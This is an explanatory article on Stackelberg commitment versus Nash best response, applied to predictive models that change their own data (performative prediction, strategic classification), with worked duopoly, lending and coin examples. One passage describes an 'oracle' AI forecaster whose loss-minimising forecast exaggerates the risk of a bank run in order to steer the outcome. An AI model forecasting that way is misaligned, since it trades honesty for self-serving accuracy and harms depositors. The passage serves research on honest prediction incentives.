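# Stackelberg commitment and Nash best response for models that affect their own data

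## What is the difference between committing and best-responding?

Some predictive models change the thing they predict. A credit score affects how people manage their money, and a traffic forecast affects which roads they take. There are two ways to choose such a model. The first is to work out how people would react to each candidate and pick the one that does best after they have reacted. The second is to take people's present behaviour as given and pick the model that suits it best. Game theorists studied both methods long before they were applied to machine learning. The first leads to a Stackelberg equilibrium, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described it in 1934. The second, if it converges, leads to a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash.

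A hypothetical lender illustrates the difference. It approves anyone who has kept at least £1,000 in a savings account for the past month, because in its old records such people repaid. Applicants learn about the rule, and some who would have fallen short borrow a few hundred pounds from a relative for the month (the study of such behaviour is called strategic classification). The approved group now includes both savers and people who borrowed to qualify, and more of the loans go unpaid.

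A lender that best-responds studies the applicants it now gets, sees that the borrowed balances cluster just above £1,000, and moves the line to £1,300. That is the best rule for its present applicants, but next month the borrowed balances will cluster just above £1,300. A lender that commits works out beforehand what applicants would do under each possible line, and finds that at £2,500 hardly anyone can borrow enough, so a balance that high is again evidence of saving. That line may well be the most profitable of all. But once it is in force, nearly all the applicants with £1,500 are genuine savers and good risks, and the lender is turning them away. An analyst who took those applicants as given would lower the line, even if £2,500 was the best line to commit to, and the borrowing would start again.

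### Players, payoffs and the two equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how well the outcome suits that player, such as profit for the lender. A player can either pick one action, which is called a pure strategy, or assign probabilities to the actions and draw one at random, which is called a mixed strategy. Players evaluate a mixed strategy by its expected payoff.

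A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff when the other players' strategies are held fixed. With two players, let u₁(s₁, s₂) be the first player's payoff when she plays s₁ and the other plays s₂. Then s₁ is a best response to s₂ if none of her other strategies earns more against s₂. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so no player has a reason to change her own. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) uses this definition.

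In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player leads and the other follows. The leader makes a commitment, which is a choice that she fixes before the follower reacts, that he knows or correctly anticipates, and that she cannot revise afterwards. The follower plays a best response to her choice s₁, written b(s₁), so the leader chooses the s₁ that maximizes u₁(s₁, b(s₁)). In a Nash equilibrium, s₁ instead maximizes u₁(s₁, s₂) with s₂ held fixed. The Nash s₂ also equals b(s₁), but only the Stackelberg leader accounts for how b(s₁) would change if she chose a different s₁.

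The follower sometimes has several best responses to the same commitment, so the definition must specify which one he chooses. Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2019), in *Be a Leader or Become a Follower*, note the two usual conventions. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and in a weak one he breaks them against her. In the first example below, the choice between them determines whether an optimal commitment exists.

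### A game with two actions each

Even the smallest games can show a gain from commitment. Mishra and colleagues borrow one from Joshua Letchford and Vincent Conitzer. One player picks a row and the other picks a column. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

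Suppose both players choose at the same time. Top earns the row player one more than Bottom whether the column player picks Left (2 against 1) or Right (4 against 3). Top therefore dominates Bottom, meaning it is her best response to either choice. The column player expects her to play Top, so he picks Left, which gives him 1, rather than Right, which would give him 0. Top and Left is the only Nash equilibrium, and the row player earns 2.

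If the row player commits to Bottom, the column player gets 0 from Left and 1 from Right, so he picks Right. She then earns 3, and he still earns 1, so he is no worse off. She gains by committing to Bottom, even though it is worse for her in every column, because her commitment changes which column he picks.

Bottom is still not a best response to Right, because once the column player has settled on Right, the row player would earn 4 by switching to Top. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, works through the same game with the row player's payoffs one lower, and points out that merely announcing Bottom would achieve nothing. The column player would foresee that she had every reason to go back on it, and would play Left. Binding herself in secret would be worse, because he would expect Top and play Left, leaving her with a payoff of 1, the lowest in the table. Mishra and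 colleagues express the requirement that a commitment be visible in causal terms. They treat a commitment as an intervention that fixes the leader's decision rule, and they count an intervention as visible to another player if that player can still adapt to it. The gain from 2 to 3 depends entirely on the column player being able to adapt. How a leader gets others to believe a commitment, and then keeps it, is a separate problem, covered later.

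She can earn more than 3 by committing to a mixed strategy, in which she plays Bottom with probability p. The column player expects 1 − p from Left and p from Right, so he prefers Right whenever p is above one half. As long as he plays Right, she earns 4(1 − p) + 3p = 4 − p, so she wants p as small as possible. At p = 0.51 she earns 3.49, and at p = 0.501 she earns 3.499.

At exactly one half he is indifferent. If he breaks the tie in her favour and plays Right, she earns 3.5, and the even mixture is her best commitment. If he breaks it against her and plays Left, the even mixture earns her only 1.5. She can then get as close to 3.5 as she likes by putting slightly more than half the weight on Bottom, but she has no best commitment, because she could always earn more by choosing a p still closer to one half. This is why most of the literature assumes that ties are broken in the leader's favour.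 The assumption matters little here, because a leader who distrusts it can remove the tie by giving up a thousandth of a unit of payoff.

Conitzer describes a general way to find such a commitment. For each action of the follower, the leader finds her best mixture among those that make that action a best response, then chooses the best of these mixtures. In this game, Left is a best response when p is at most one half, and the leader's best mixture in that range is to always play Top, which earns her 2. Right is a best response when p is at least one half, and her best mixture in that range earns 3.5. Each step is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, so the procedure is fast even for large tables. Nobody knows a comparably fast method for finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game.

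The even mixture earns the row player 3.5 only because the column player has to choose his column knowing the odds but not the outcome. If she instead tossed a coin to decide which row to commit to, and showed him the result before he chose, he would answer Top with Left and Bottom with Right. She would earn 2 half the time and 3 the other half, an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 she gets by always committing to Bottom.

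### Two firms and one market

The row player had only two rows to choose from, and she did best by committing to a mix of them. In the example von Stackelberg had in mind, the leader chooses from a continuous range, which is closer to what a lender does when setting a threshold or an engineer does when setting a model's parameters.

Two firms sell the same good and have no costs. If the first produces q₁ and the second q₂, the price is 12 − q₁ − q₂, so the first firm's profit is q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂) and the second's is q₂(12 − q₁ − q₂). The first firm's best response to a fixed q₂ is the quantity that maximises its profit, q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2. Similarly, the second firm's best response to a fixed q₁ is q₂ = (12 − q₁)/2.

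When the firms choose at the same time, both rules must hold, and the only solution is for each firm to produce 4. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16. This case is named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who analysed it in the nineteenth century. *Stackelberg equilibrium*, a teaching handout from the University of California, Davis, gives the general formula. If the price is a − bQ, where Q is total output, and each unit costs c to produce, each firm produces (a − c)/3b.

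Now suppose the first firm commits to its output and the second observes it. The second will produce (12 − q₁)/2 for any q₁, so the first can substitute that for q₂ in its own profit, which becomes q₁(12 − q₁)/2. This is largest at q₁ = 6. The second firm then produces 3, the price falls to 3, and the profits are 18 for the first firm and 9 for the second.

The first firm has raised its profit from 16 to 18, but its output of 6 is not a best response to the second firm's output of 3. The best response is (12 − 3)/2 = 4.5, which would sell at a price of 4.5 and earn 20.25 if the second firm stayed at 3. The first firm therefore seems to be forgoing 2.25 in profit, and a consultant who saw only the current state of the market would tell it to cut production by a quarter.

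The consultant's advice fails because the second firm produces 3 in response to the leader's output of 6. If the leader committed to 4.5, the second firm would produce 3.75 and the leader would earn 16.875.

| First firm's output | Its profit if the second firm stays at 3 | The second firm's reply | Its profit after that reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 4.5 | 20.25 | 3.75 | 16.875 |
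| 5 | 20 | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 18 | 3 | 18 |
| 7 | 14 | 2.5 | 17.5 |

Committing differs from best-responding only in taking into account how the world responds to the choice. Best-responding means picking the highest entry in the second column, which holds the world fixed, and that entry is at 4.5. Committing means picking the highest entry in the last column, which includes the world's response, and that entry is at 6.

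Producing more affects the leader's profit directly and also indirectly, through the rival's response. When the leader produces 6 and the rival 3, the direct effect of extra output, with the rival's output fixed, is 12 − 2q₁ − q₂ = −3 per unit, because extra output lowers the price on everything the leader sells. But the rival cuts back by half a unit for every unit the leader adds, which raises the price on the leader's 6 units and is worth +3. The two effects cancel, so 6 maximizes the leader's profit. A firm that best-responds counts only the direct effect. At the Nash outcome of 4 and 4, that effect is zero, so 4 is a best response. The indirect effect there is +2, so a firm able to commit would produce more.

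The leader also loses its advantage if it can revise its output. Starting from 6 and 3, it would cut its output to 4.5 and earn 20.25 for one round. The rival would then raise its output to 3.75, the leader would cut to 4.125, the rival would raise to 3.9375, and the two would converge to 4 and 4, where the leader is back to earning 16.

The follower does worse here than in the table with two rows, earning 9 instead of the 16 it would earn in simultaneous play. *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (von Stengel, 2010) studies symmetric games between two firms with a single symmetric Nash equilibrium, where each firm's payoff along its own best-response curve steadily rises or steadily falls with the rival's choice. It proves that the follower in such games earns either more than the leader or less than it would in simultaneous play. The leader's gain alone doesn't tell us how others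 fare. In this market the follower loses but buyers gain, because total output rises from 8 to 9 and the price falls from 4 to 3.

### Can it hurt to commit?

In both examples the leader got more than her Nash payoff. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved more generally that in finite two-player games where the leader can commit to a mixed strategy, her equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as her Nash payoffs in the simultaneous game.

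Conitzer offers a short argument that the leader's best commitment gives her at least as high a payoff as any Nash equilibrium, provided the follower breaks ties in her favour. Suppose she commits to her strategy from a Nash equilibrium. The follower's equilibrium strategy is still a best response, so he will switch only to another best response that is at least as good for her. This commitment therefore gives her at least her equilibrium payoff, and her best commitment does at least as well. Without the assumption about ties, her payoff in some games may fall anywhere in an interval, because she cannot remove a tie by slightly adjusting her strategy. Von Stengel and Zamir showed that this interval compares favourably with the corresponding interval of Nash payoffs.

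Their theorem also covers correlated equilibrium, a looser notion than Nash equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions from a distribution that both players know and privately tells each player which action to take. The distribution is an equilibrium if neither player gains by disobeying. The best correlated equilibrium for the row player maximises her expected payoff, subject to the constraints that the column player wants to obey and that she does too. Conitzer and Dmytro Korzhyk noticed that the row player's optimal mixed commitment solves the same problem without the constraints on her own obedience. Removing constraints can never lower a maximum, so as leader she does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium.

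In the table with two rows, Top dominates Bottom, so the row player would disobey any instruction to play Bottom, and no equilibrium of the simultaneous game puts any weight on it. Commitment removes this constraint because a leader's action doesn't have to be a best response. The leader's entire advantage comes from the fact that the follower must still best-respond while she does not.

The theorem applies to two players, and von Stengel and Zamir report that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more. A lender with thousands of applicants can still add up their responses and treat them as one large follower if each applicant cares only about the lender's rule and not about what other applicants do. The lender can't do this when applicants compete for a fixed number of loans.

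It also matters whether the leader can commit to a mixed strategy. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins a unit from the second if the sides match and loses a unit if they differ. With simultaneous play, the only Nash equilibrium has both players choosing heads and tails with equal probability, and each expects to earn 0. If the first player leads and commits to heads, the second plays tails and she loses 1 for certain. Committing to tails is no better, so committing to a pure strategy can be worse than not committing. If she can instead commit to playing heads with probability p, the follower picks whichever side hurts her more, and her expected payoff is −|2p − 1|. At p = 0.6 she expects to lose 0.2 a round. At p = 0.5 she expects 0, as in simultaneous play, and her opponent gains nothing from knowing her strategy.

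The leader does not beat her Nash payoff here either, and the same is true in every finite zero-sum game, meaning a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. In such a game, the follower's best reply is also the worst one for the leader, so she does best by committing to the mixture with the highest guaranteed payoff. The follower has a mixture of his own that keeps her payoff as low as he can guarantee, whatever she plays. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two payoffs are equal. Her Nash payoff must be the same, because in simultaneous play she would switch to her mixture if she were getting less, and he would switch to his if she were getting more. Ties don't change this result, since whenever the follower is indifferent between two replies, the leader is too.

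Conitzer mentions that security games, which need not be zero-sum, have a similar property. In a security game, a defender spreads guards over a set of targets and an attacker picks one target. Under a mild condition (guards who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of them), every optimal mixed commitment for the defender is also one of her Nash equilibrium strategies.

The agreement in zero-sum games depends on mixing, which machine learning often doesn't use. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, discusses training one system against an adversary that tries to disrupt it. If the programmer trains the adversary to convergence before each update of the main system, the main system is a leader. If both are updated at the same rate, the game is simultaneous. The payoffs sum to zero either way, yet he notes that the two versions have different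 solutions. Each side typically settles on a single set of network weights rather than a probability mixture over many, so it is closer to the player who has to show heads or tails outright than to the one who may toss the coin.

*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) also proves a converse for finite games. Except in games with certain ties, if a pure strategy is the best of all commitments, including mixed ones, it forms a Nash equilibrium with the follower's reply. To see why, suppose that the leader commits to a pure action, the follower has exactly one best reply, and another action would earn her more against that reply. She could then play the other action with a small enough probability that his reply stays the same, and earn more, so her original commitment was not the best one. Committing to Bottom was not optimal for this reason, since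 the row player could play Top up to half the time and the column player would still choose Right.

This argument does not apply to the duopoly, where the leader's best commitment was the pure quantity 6, which is not a Nash strategy. If the leader instead produced 4.5 with a small probability ε, it would gain about 2.25ε if the second firm's output stayed the same. But the second firm responds to any change in the average output it expects, however small, and would raise its own production by 0.75ε. On 6 units that costs the leader 4.5ε, twice the gain. A lender's applicants are more like the second firm than like the column player, because there are many of them and some are slightly better able than others to borrow a balance for a month. Every small move of the line therefore changes how many of them do it.

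## How does a model that changes its own data fit these two solutions?

A predictive model uses known facts about a case, called features, to predict an outcome. A lender's model might estimate an applicant's probability of default from their income and number of open credit lines. The trainer chooses a loss function, which assigns a number to each error, and adjusts the model's parameters (a list of numbers, θ) to minimize the average loss on past cases. This assumes that future cases will come from the same distribution as past ones, whichever model is in use.

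In *Performative Prediction* (2021), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues drop that assumption. They call a prediction performative if making it changes the thing it predicts. In one of their examples, a bank charges high interest to applicants its model rates as risky, and the higher payments make them more likely to default.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, trace this concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would alter the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true, because if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes.

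### The distribution map and the two definitions

Perdomo and colleagues describe the world's reaction with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying the model θ. Because D(θ) describes the causal effect of setting the model to θ, it can differ from the distribution recorded in periods when θ happened to be in use.

The distribution map is a strong simplification. It has no memory, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution, whatever happened in between. It also leaves out the mechanism, so the same kind of map can represent applicants who borrow to reach a threshold, borrowers who struggle to repay at a high interest rate, and drivers who switch roads after a traffic forecast.

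Let L(θ, φ) be the expected loss of model φ on the data that model θ induces. Perdomo and colleagues call this the decoupled performative risk. The first model is the one in use, and the second is only scored on the resulting data, as when an analyst tests a proposed replacement on last month's records. When the two are the same, L(θ, θ) is the performative risk, the loss of a model on the data it induces itself. The two solutions are then:

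- θ is optimal if L(θ, θ) ≤ L(φ, φ) for every model φ.
- θ is stable if L(θ, θ) ≤ L(θ, φ) for every model φ.

The two definitions differ only in the data used to evaluate each alternative model φ. A model θ is "performatively optimal" if no φ would do better on the data φ would induce than θ does on the data θ induces. It is "performatively stable" if no φ would do better than θ on the data θ has already induced.

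*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), includes a contour plot that can be read as a grid with a row for each deployed model and a column for each scored model. The diagonal holds the performative risks, where each model is scored on the data that its own deployment produces. An optimal model has the lowest entry on the diagonal, while a stable model has a diagonal entry that is the lowest in its own row. An analyst can therefore check stability with data from one deployment, but checking optimality requires the whole diagonal, and the other entries on it depend on how people would react to models that are not in use.

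### A forecast of a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which the model is a single number. A newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast p of the probability that a bank will suffer a run, and readers take it into account when deciding whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is then

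f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Suppose the loss is the squared error, where the outcome counts as 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't. If the newspaper publishes p and an analyst scores some other forecast r on the result, the expected loss is

L(p, r) = f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (f(p) − r)².

The first term measures how uncertain the outcome is, and the second measures how far r is from the true probability. With p held fixed, changing r affects only the second term, which is zero when r = f(p). So a forecast is stable exactly when p = f(p), which happens at 10%, 60% and 90%.

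| Published forecast | Resulting probability of a run | Expected loss of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 94.6% | 92.6% | 0.069 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The optimal forecast is 100%, which is not stable. With that forecast, the probability of a run is 94.6%, so the forecast overstates the risk. It still has the lowest loss because it makes the outcome easier to predict. The loss function does not include the harm of a run.

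An analyst who took the 94.6% as given would recommend publishing 94.6% instead, which would have a lower loss on the existing data, 0.051. But publishing it would reassure a few depositors, so the probability of a run would fall to 92.6% and the loss would rise to 0.069. The consultant in the duopoly made the same mistake by telling the leader to cut its output from 6 to 4.5.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways in which a new model can achieve a low loss. If φ is in use now and θ would replace it, the performative risk of θ is

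L(θ, θ) = L(φ, θ) + [L(θ, θ) − L(φ, θ)].

They call reducing the first term "learning", because it fits the world as it is, and reducing the term in brackets "steering", because it moves the world to where θ does better. If the newspaper currently publishes 90%, its loss is 0.090. On the same data, a forecast of 100% would have a higher loss, 0.100. But publishing it would change depositors' behaviour, making the term in brackets −0.046 and the total loss 0.054. The whole improvement comes from steering. A newspaper that best-responds minimizes only the first term, so it stays at 90%.

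### Turning the data into a player

A Nash or Stackelberg equilibrium needs at least two players, but the bank-run example has only one decision-maker. Oesterheld and colleagues add a second player in what they call the oracle game, named after proposals for "oracle" AI systems that only make forecasts. The predictor chooses a forecast p, and the second player chooses a probability q, which represents how the world turns out.

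A strictly proper scoring rule sets the payoffs. Let S(p, q) be the expected score of forecast p when outcomes follow q. Strictly proper means that, for every q, the forecast p = q has a higher expected score than any other forecast. Negative squared error is an example. The predictor's payoff is S(p, q), so its best response to q is p = q. The second player's payoff is S(q, f(p)), so its best response to p is q = f(p).

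If both choose at the same time, the proof takes three steps:

1. Because the rule is strictly proper, the second player's only best response to p is q = f(p).
2. For the same reason, the predictor's only best response to q is p = q.
3. Both conditions hold together exactly when p = f(p), and these are the stable forecasts.

If the predictor moves first, the second player sees p and replies with f(p). The predictor therefore chooses the p that maximises S(p, f(p)), which is by definition an optimal forecast. The two versions differ only in the order of moves.

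In the bank-run example, the simultaneous game has three Nash equilibria, in which both players choose 10%, 60% or 90%. A predictor who moves first chooses 100%, and the second player replies with 94.6%. That pair isn't a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, since the predictor would switch to 94.6% if the second player's choice were fixed.

The construction extends to models that are not probability forecasts. The second player chooses a data distribution Q, and his payoff is minus the distance between Q and D(θ). His best response to any θ is therefore Q = D(θ). The modeller's payoff is minus her expected loss on Q. The pair (θ, Q) is a Nash equilibrium exactly when Q = D(θ) and θ has the lowest expected loss on Q, which makes θ stable. If she moves first, he responds with D(θ), so she minimises L(θ, θ).

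This makes the labels exact, but the second player is only a modeling device. Data have no payoffs, so the player is given payoffs only to make its best response reproduce the distribution map. Any other payoffs with the same best responses would work equally well, even if they were a hundred times as large. Asking whether this player gains or loses when the predictor leads is therefore meaningless, although one can ask that about the second firm in the duopoly. The depositors in the bank-run example do have something at stake, but f describes only how they react.

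A Stackelberg leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium if the follower breaks ties in her favour. Similarly, an optimal model has a performative risk no higher than that of any stable model, because the optimum is chosen from all models, including the stable ones. This result needs no assumption about ties. D(θ) is a single distribution, so the definition of D already fixes which reaction people choose when they are indifferent between two.

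Oesterheld and colleagues also connect the simultaneous game to ratifiable decisions. A decision is ratifiable if it still looks best to someone who has settled on it. A later section discusses this connection.

### Applicants with payoffs of their own

In strategic classification, the followers are real people, such as applicants who borrow to reach a lender's savings threshold. Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a special case of performative prediction and build the distribution map from the applicants' choices. The map starts from a base distribution of features x and outcomes y, as they would be if nobody responded to a model. Each applicant then picks the new features x′ that maximise u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x), where u is the benefit of being scored at x′ by model θ and c is the cost of moving from x to x′. The lender sees x′ and the original y.

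In their simulations, a higher score θ·x′ means a higher predicted risk of default, so applicants want it to be low. The benefit is −θ·x′ and the cost is ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε), where a larger ε makes features cheaper to change. With a single feature, the applicant maximises

−θx′ − (x′ − x)²/(2ε).

Setting the derivative with respect to x′ to zero gives −θ − (x′ − x)/ε = 0, so her best response is

x′ = x − εθ.

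With several features, the same formula applies to each one. D(θ) is therefore the distribution of (x − εθ, y) when (x, y) comes from the base distribution. If θ = 0.5 and ε = 2, every applicant lowers the feature by 1, which improves her score by 0.5 and costs her 0.25.

A small example, simple enough to solve by hand, shows what this does to the lender's choice. Suppose x has mean 0 and variance 1, the outcome is y = 2x, and ε = 1. The lender predicts y by multiplying the observed feature by a number. If the deployed number is θ, applicants lower the feature by θ, and the error of another number φ on their data is 2x − φ(x − θ). Squaring this and averaging over applicants gives

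L(θ, φ) = (2 − φ)² + θ²φ².

A lender that best-responds treats the applicants' shift of θ as fixed and minimises its loss by choosing the weight φ = 2/(1 + θ²). This weight equals θ when θ = 1, so that is the stable model, with a loss of 2. A lender that commits minimises (2 − θ)² + θ⁴, which gives a weight of about 0.835 and a loss of about 1.84. The committing lender gives the feature less weight because it takes into account that a lower weight makes applicants shift less.

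The gap depends on the lender's formula having no constant term. All applicants shift by the same amount, so a lender that could add a constant would undo the shift. It would then predict perfectly with a weight of 2, and that model would be both stable and optimal.

In this case, the payoffs that define the equilibria belong to actual players, the lender and the applicants. If the lender moves first and the applicants react to the model it deploys, the lender's best choice is the optimal model, which Perdomo and colleagues identify with the Stackelberg equilibrium. If both sides choose at once, then in a Nash equilibrium the applicants best-respond to θ, which makes the data D(θ), and θ has the lowest loss on those data, which makes it stable. The applicants can count as one follower here because no applicant's payoff depends on what the others do.

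Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, prove a similar equivalence for a different kind of problem. A decision-maker wants to minimise an objective while meeting a performance requirement with high probability. Agents respond by changing the distribution of conditions under which she has to meet it, and they incur a penalty for departing from their usual behaviour. A decision and an action by the agents form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the decision is the best one for the conditions it brings about. The proof requires the agents' best response to be unique, or ties to be broken consistently. Otherwise the agents could be best-responding in the equilibrium and still produce a different distribution from the one the map assigns to that decision.

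The simulated applicants are much simpler than real ones. Perdomo and colleagues took the base distribution from a public credit-scoring dataset but assumed how applicants would react, so the simulation is not evidence of how borrowers behave. They let applicants change some features, such as the number of open credit lines, but not others, such as age. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a common version of the set-up in which every feature is equally easy to change, and point out that nobody can change how often they paid late in the past.

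Both versions also leave outcomes unchanged, so an applicant who closes a credit line looks safer but is no more likely to repay. But when the bank charges risky applicants more interest, its model changes whether they default. That case still has a distribution map, but it isn't strategic classification in this sense.

### Conflicting uses of "Nash equilibrium"

Published sources appear to contradict each other about which solution the Nash equilibrium matches. In an appendix on Stackelberg games, Kehrenberg and colleagues say that the leader's best action and the follower's reply to it form a Nash equilibrium, and conclude that the Nash equilibrium "corresponds to performative optimality". Oesterheld and colleagues match it with stability instead, as do Zhu and Han.

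Kehrenberg and colleagues use the ordinary definition of a Nash equilibrium. The duopoly is a counterexample to the claim that an optimal model is always a Nash equilibrium in that sense, because the leader's best commitment of 6 was not a best response to the follower's 3. The claim would also mean that an optimal model is always stable, but they correctly state elsewhere in the survey that it need not be.

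The claim holds on one reading. In a game with successive moves, the follower's strategy is a complete rule that gives his reply to everything the leader might do. In the duopoly, the rule is to produce (12 − q₁)/2. If the leader holds that rule fixed, rather than the 3 units it yields, her best response is to produce 6. Similarly, an optimal model is a best response to the whole map D(·), while a stable model is a best response to the single distribution D(θ).

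Even on this reading, whether a Nash equilibrium gives the Stackelberg outcome depends on the follower's rule. Suppose the second firm threatens to produce 6 units unless the leader produces 4, in which case it will also produce 4. The leader can earn at most 9 by defying the threat and earns 16 by giving in, so she produces 4. Neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone, so this is also a Nash equilibrium of the sequential game, although its outcome is the one from simultaneous play. But the threat is empty. If the leader produced 6 anyway, the second firm would earn nothing by carrying out the threat and 9 by producing 3. Game theorists rule out such equilibria by requiring the follower's rule to be a best response to every possible move by the leader, a condition called subgame perfection. A distribution map can't contain empty threats, because D(θ) is by definition the data distribution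 that would result from deploying θ.

Work on several competing modellers uses the term in yet another way. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2023), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, consider settings such as banks competing for the same borrowers, where each bank's data depend on every bank's model. If bank i deploys θᵢ and its rivals deploy θ₋ᵢ, its data follow Dᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ). Narang and colleagues define two equilibria:

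- In a Nash equilibrium, each bank's model has the lowest loss given its rivals' models, and the bank takes into account that its data would change if it deployed something else.
- In a performatively stable equilibrium, each bank's model has the lowest loss given its rivals' models and its own current data.

Banks that retrain without anticipating any reaction can end up in a performatively stable equilibrium. Even there, a bank may still be able to lower its loss by accounting for its model's effect on borrowers and changing the model. With only one bank, there are no rivals' models to hold fixed, so, as Narang and colleagues note, the Nash equilibrium reduces to the optimal model, which is the Stackelberg solution.

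In their Nash equilibrium, the banks best-respond to each other, while each acts as a leader towards the borrowers. Narang and colleagues mention that the modellers may also be in a Stackelberg game with the people they score, and that their distribution maps account for it. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, use the term in the same way and write the Nash equilibrium as θ with the subscript PO, for "performatively optimal".

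| Source | What the modeller holds fixed | What "Nash equilibrium" means with one modeller |
|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld and colleagues | The data | Stable model |
| Zhu and Han | The agents' behaviour | Stable model |
| Kehrenberg and colleagues | The follower's reaction rule | Optimal model |
| Narang and colleagues | The rivals' models | Optimal model |
| Zhang and colleagues | The rivals' models | Optimal model |

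When one modeller faces one population, the ordinary definition settles which label to use. The Nash equilibrium is the stable model.

The choice between the Stackelberg and Nash labels can matter much less when there are many modellers. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a simplified prediction market in which the public forecast is a weighted average of the traders' forecasts, and each trader is scored on his own. A trader who supplies half the market's money can move the public forecast, so he has a reason to steer the outcome. A trader who supplies a thousandth of the money can hardly move it, and scores best by being accurate. If every trader supplies only a small share, the market's equilibrium forecast is close to a stable one, even though each trader takes his own influence into account.

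## When do the two solutions coincide, and how far apart can they be?

A lender that ignored its effect on applicants settled on a weight of 1, and a lender that took it into account chose 0.835. Some calculus shows when two such answers agree. Suppose L(θ, φ) is smooth. A small change in the deployed model changes L(θ, θ) through both arguments, so by the chain rule

slope of L(θ, θ) = ∂L/∂φ + ∂L/∂θ, with both terms evaluated at φ = θ.

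The term ∂L/∂φ is the rate at which the loss changes when only the scored model changes, and ∂L/∂θ is the rate when only the data change. They correspond to learning and steering for a very small step, so we can call them the "learning slope" and the "steering slope".

A stable model minimises L(θ, φ) over φ, so its learning slope is zero unless it lies at the edge of the allowed range. At an optimal model inside the range, the two slopes sum to zero. A stable model inside the range can therefore be optimal only if its steering slope is also zero, which means that moving the data slightly would bring no gain.

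The lender's loss was L(θ, φ) = (2 − φ)² + θ²φ², and its steering slope is 2θφ². At the stable weight of 1 that slope is 2, so cutting the weight by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.02. At an optimal model that isn't stable, the two slopes are non-zero and cancel, as −3 and +3 do in the duopoly.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, write the slope as the same sum. They explain that the steering slope is harder to obtain because it depends on how the distribution would change under a different model, which the modeller usually doesn't know.

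A stable model's steering slope is zero when a slightly different deployment would make the data neither easier nor harder to predict. To see why, let m(θ) be the lowest loss that any model could achieve on the data that θ induces. A stable model achieves m(θ), and its steering slope equals the slope of m, because although the best-fitting φ changes when θ changes a little, that change has almost no effect on the loss near a minimum.

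This also gives a sufficient condition that needs no calculus. If no other deployment leads to a lower m than a stable model θ does, θ is optimal, because for every φ

L(φ, φ) ≥ m(φ) ≥ m(θ) = L(θ, θ).

The simplest case is a model that does not affect its data, where m is the same for every θ. Another is the lender that could add a constant to its formula, where m was always zero.

### A biased coin

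Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. A feature X is +1 or −1, and the outcome Y is 1 with probability ½ + μX + εθX and 0 otherwise. The model predicts that probability as ½ + θX, and the loss is the squared error. The positive number μ measures how informative the feature is, and ε measures how strongly the outcome follows the prediction.

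When θ is deployed and X = +1, the true probability is q = ½ + μ + εθ. A model φ predicts ½ + φ, so its expected loss is q(1 − q) + (q − ½ − φ)². The case X = −1 is a mirror image with the same loss. Multiplying out gives

L(θ, φ) = ¼ − 2φ(μ + εθ) + φ².

The learning slope is 2(φ − μ − εθ). Setting it to zero with φ = θ gives the stable model, θ = μ/(1 − ε). The steering slope is −2εφ, which is not zero there unless ε is zero, so the two solutions differ whenever the coin reacts at all. To find the optimal model, set φ = θ first:

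L(θ, θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

This is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). Perdomo and colleagues require ε to be less than ½ − μ, which also keeps the optimal prediction below 100%.

The table shows four models for the case X = +1, with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25. As in the bank-run example, the loss has two parts, here labelled variance and squared bias.

| Model θ | Prediction | True probability | Variance | Squared bias | Loss |
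|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 70% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0.0025 | 0.1900 |
| 0.267 (stable) | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.1789 | 0 | 0.1789 |
| 0.4 (optimal) | 90% | 80% | 0.1600 | 0.0100 | 0.1700 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 82.5% | 0.1444 | 0.0306 | 0.1750 |

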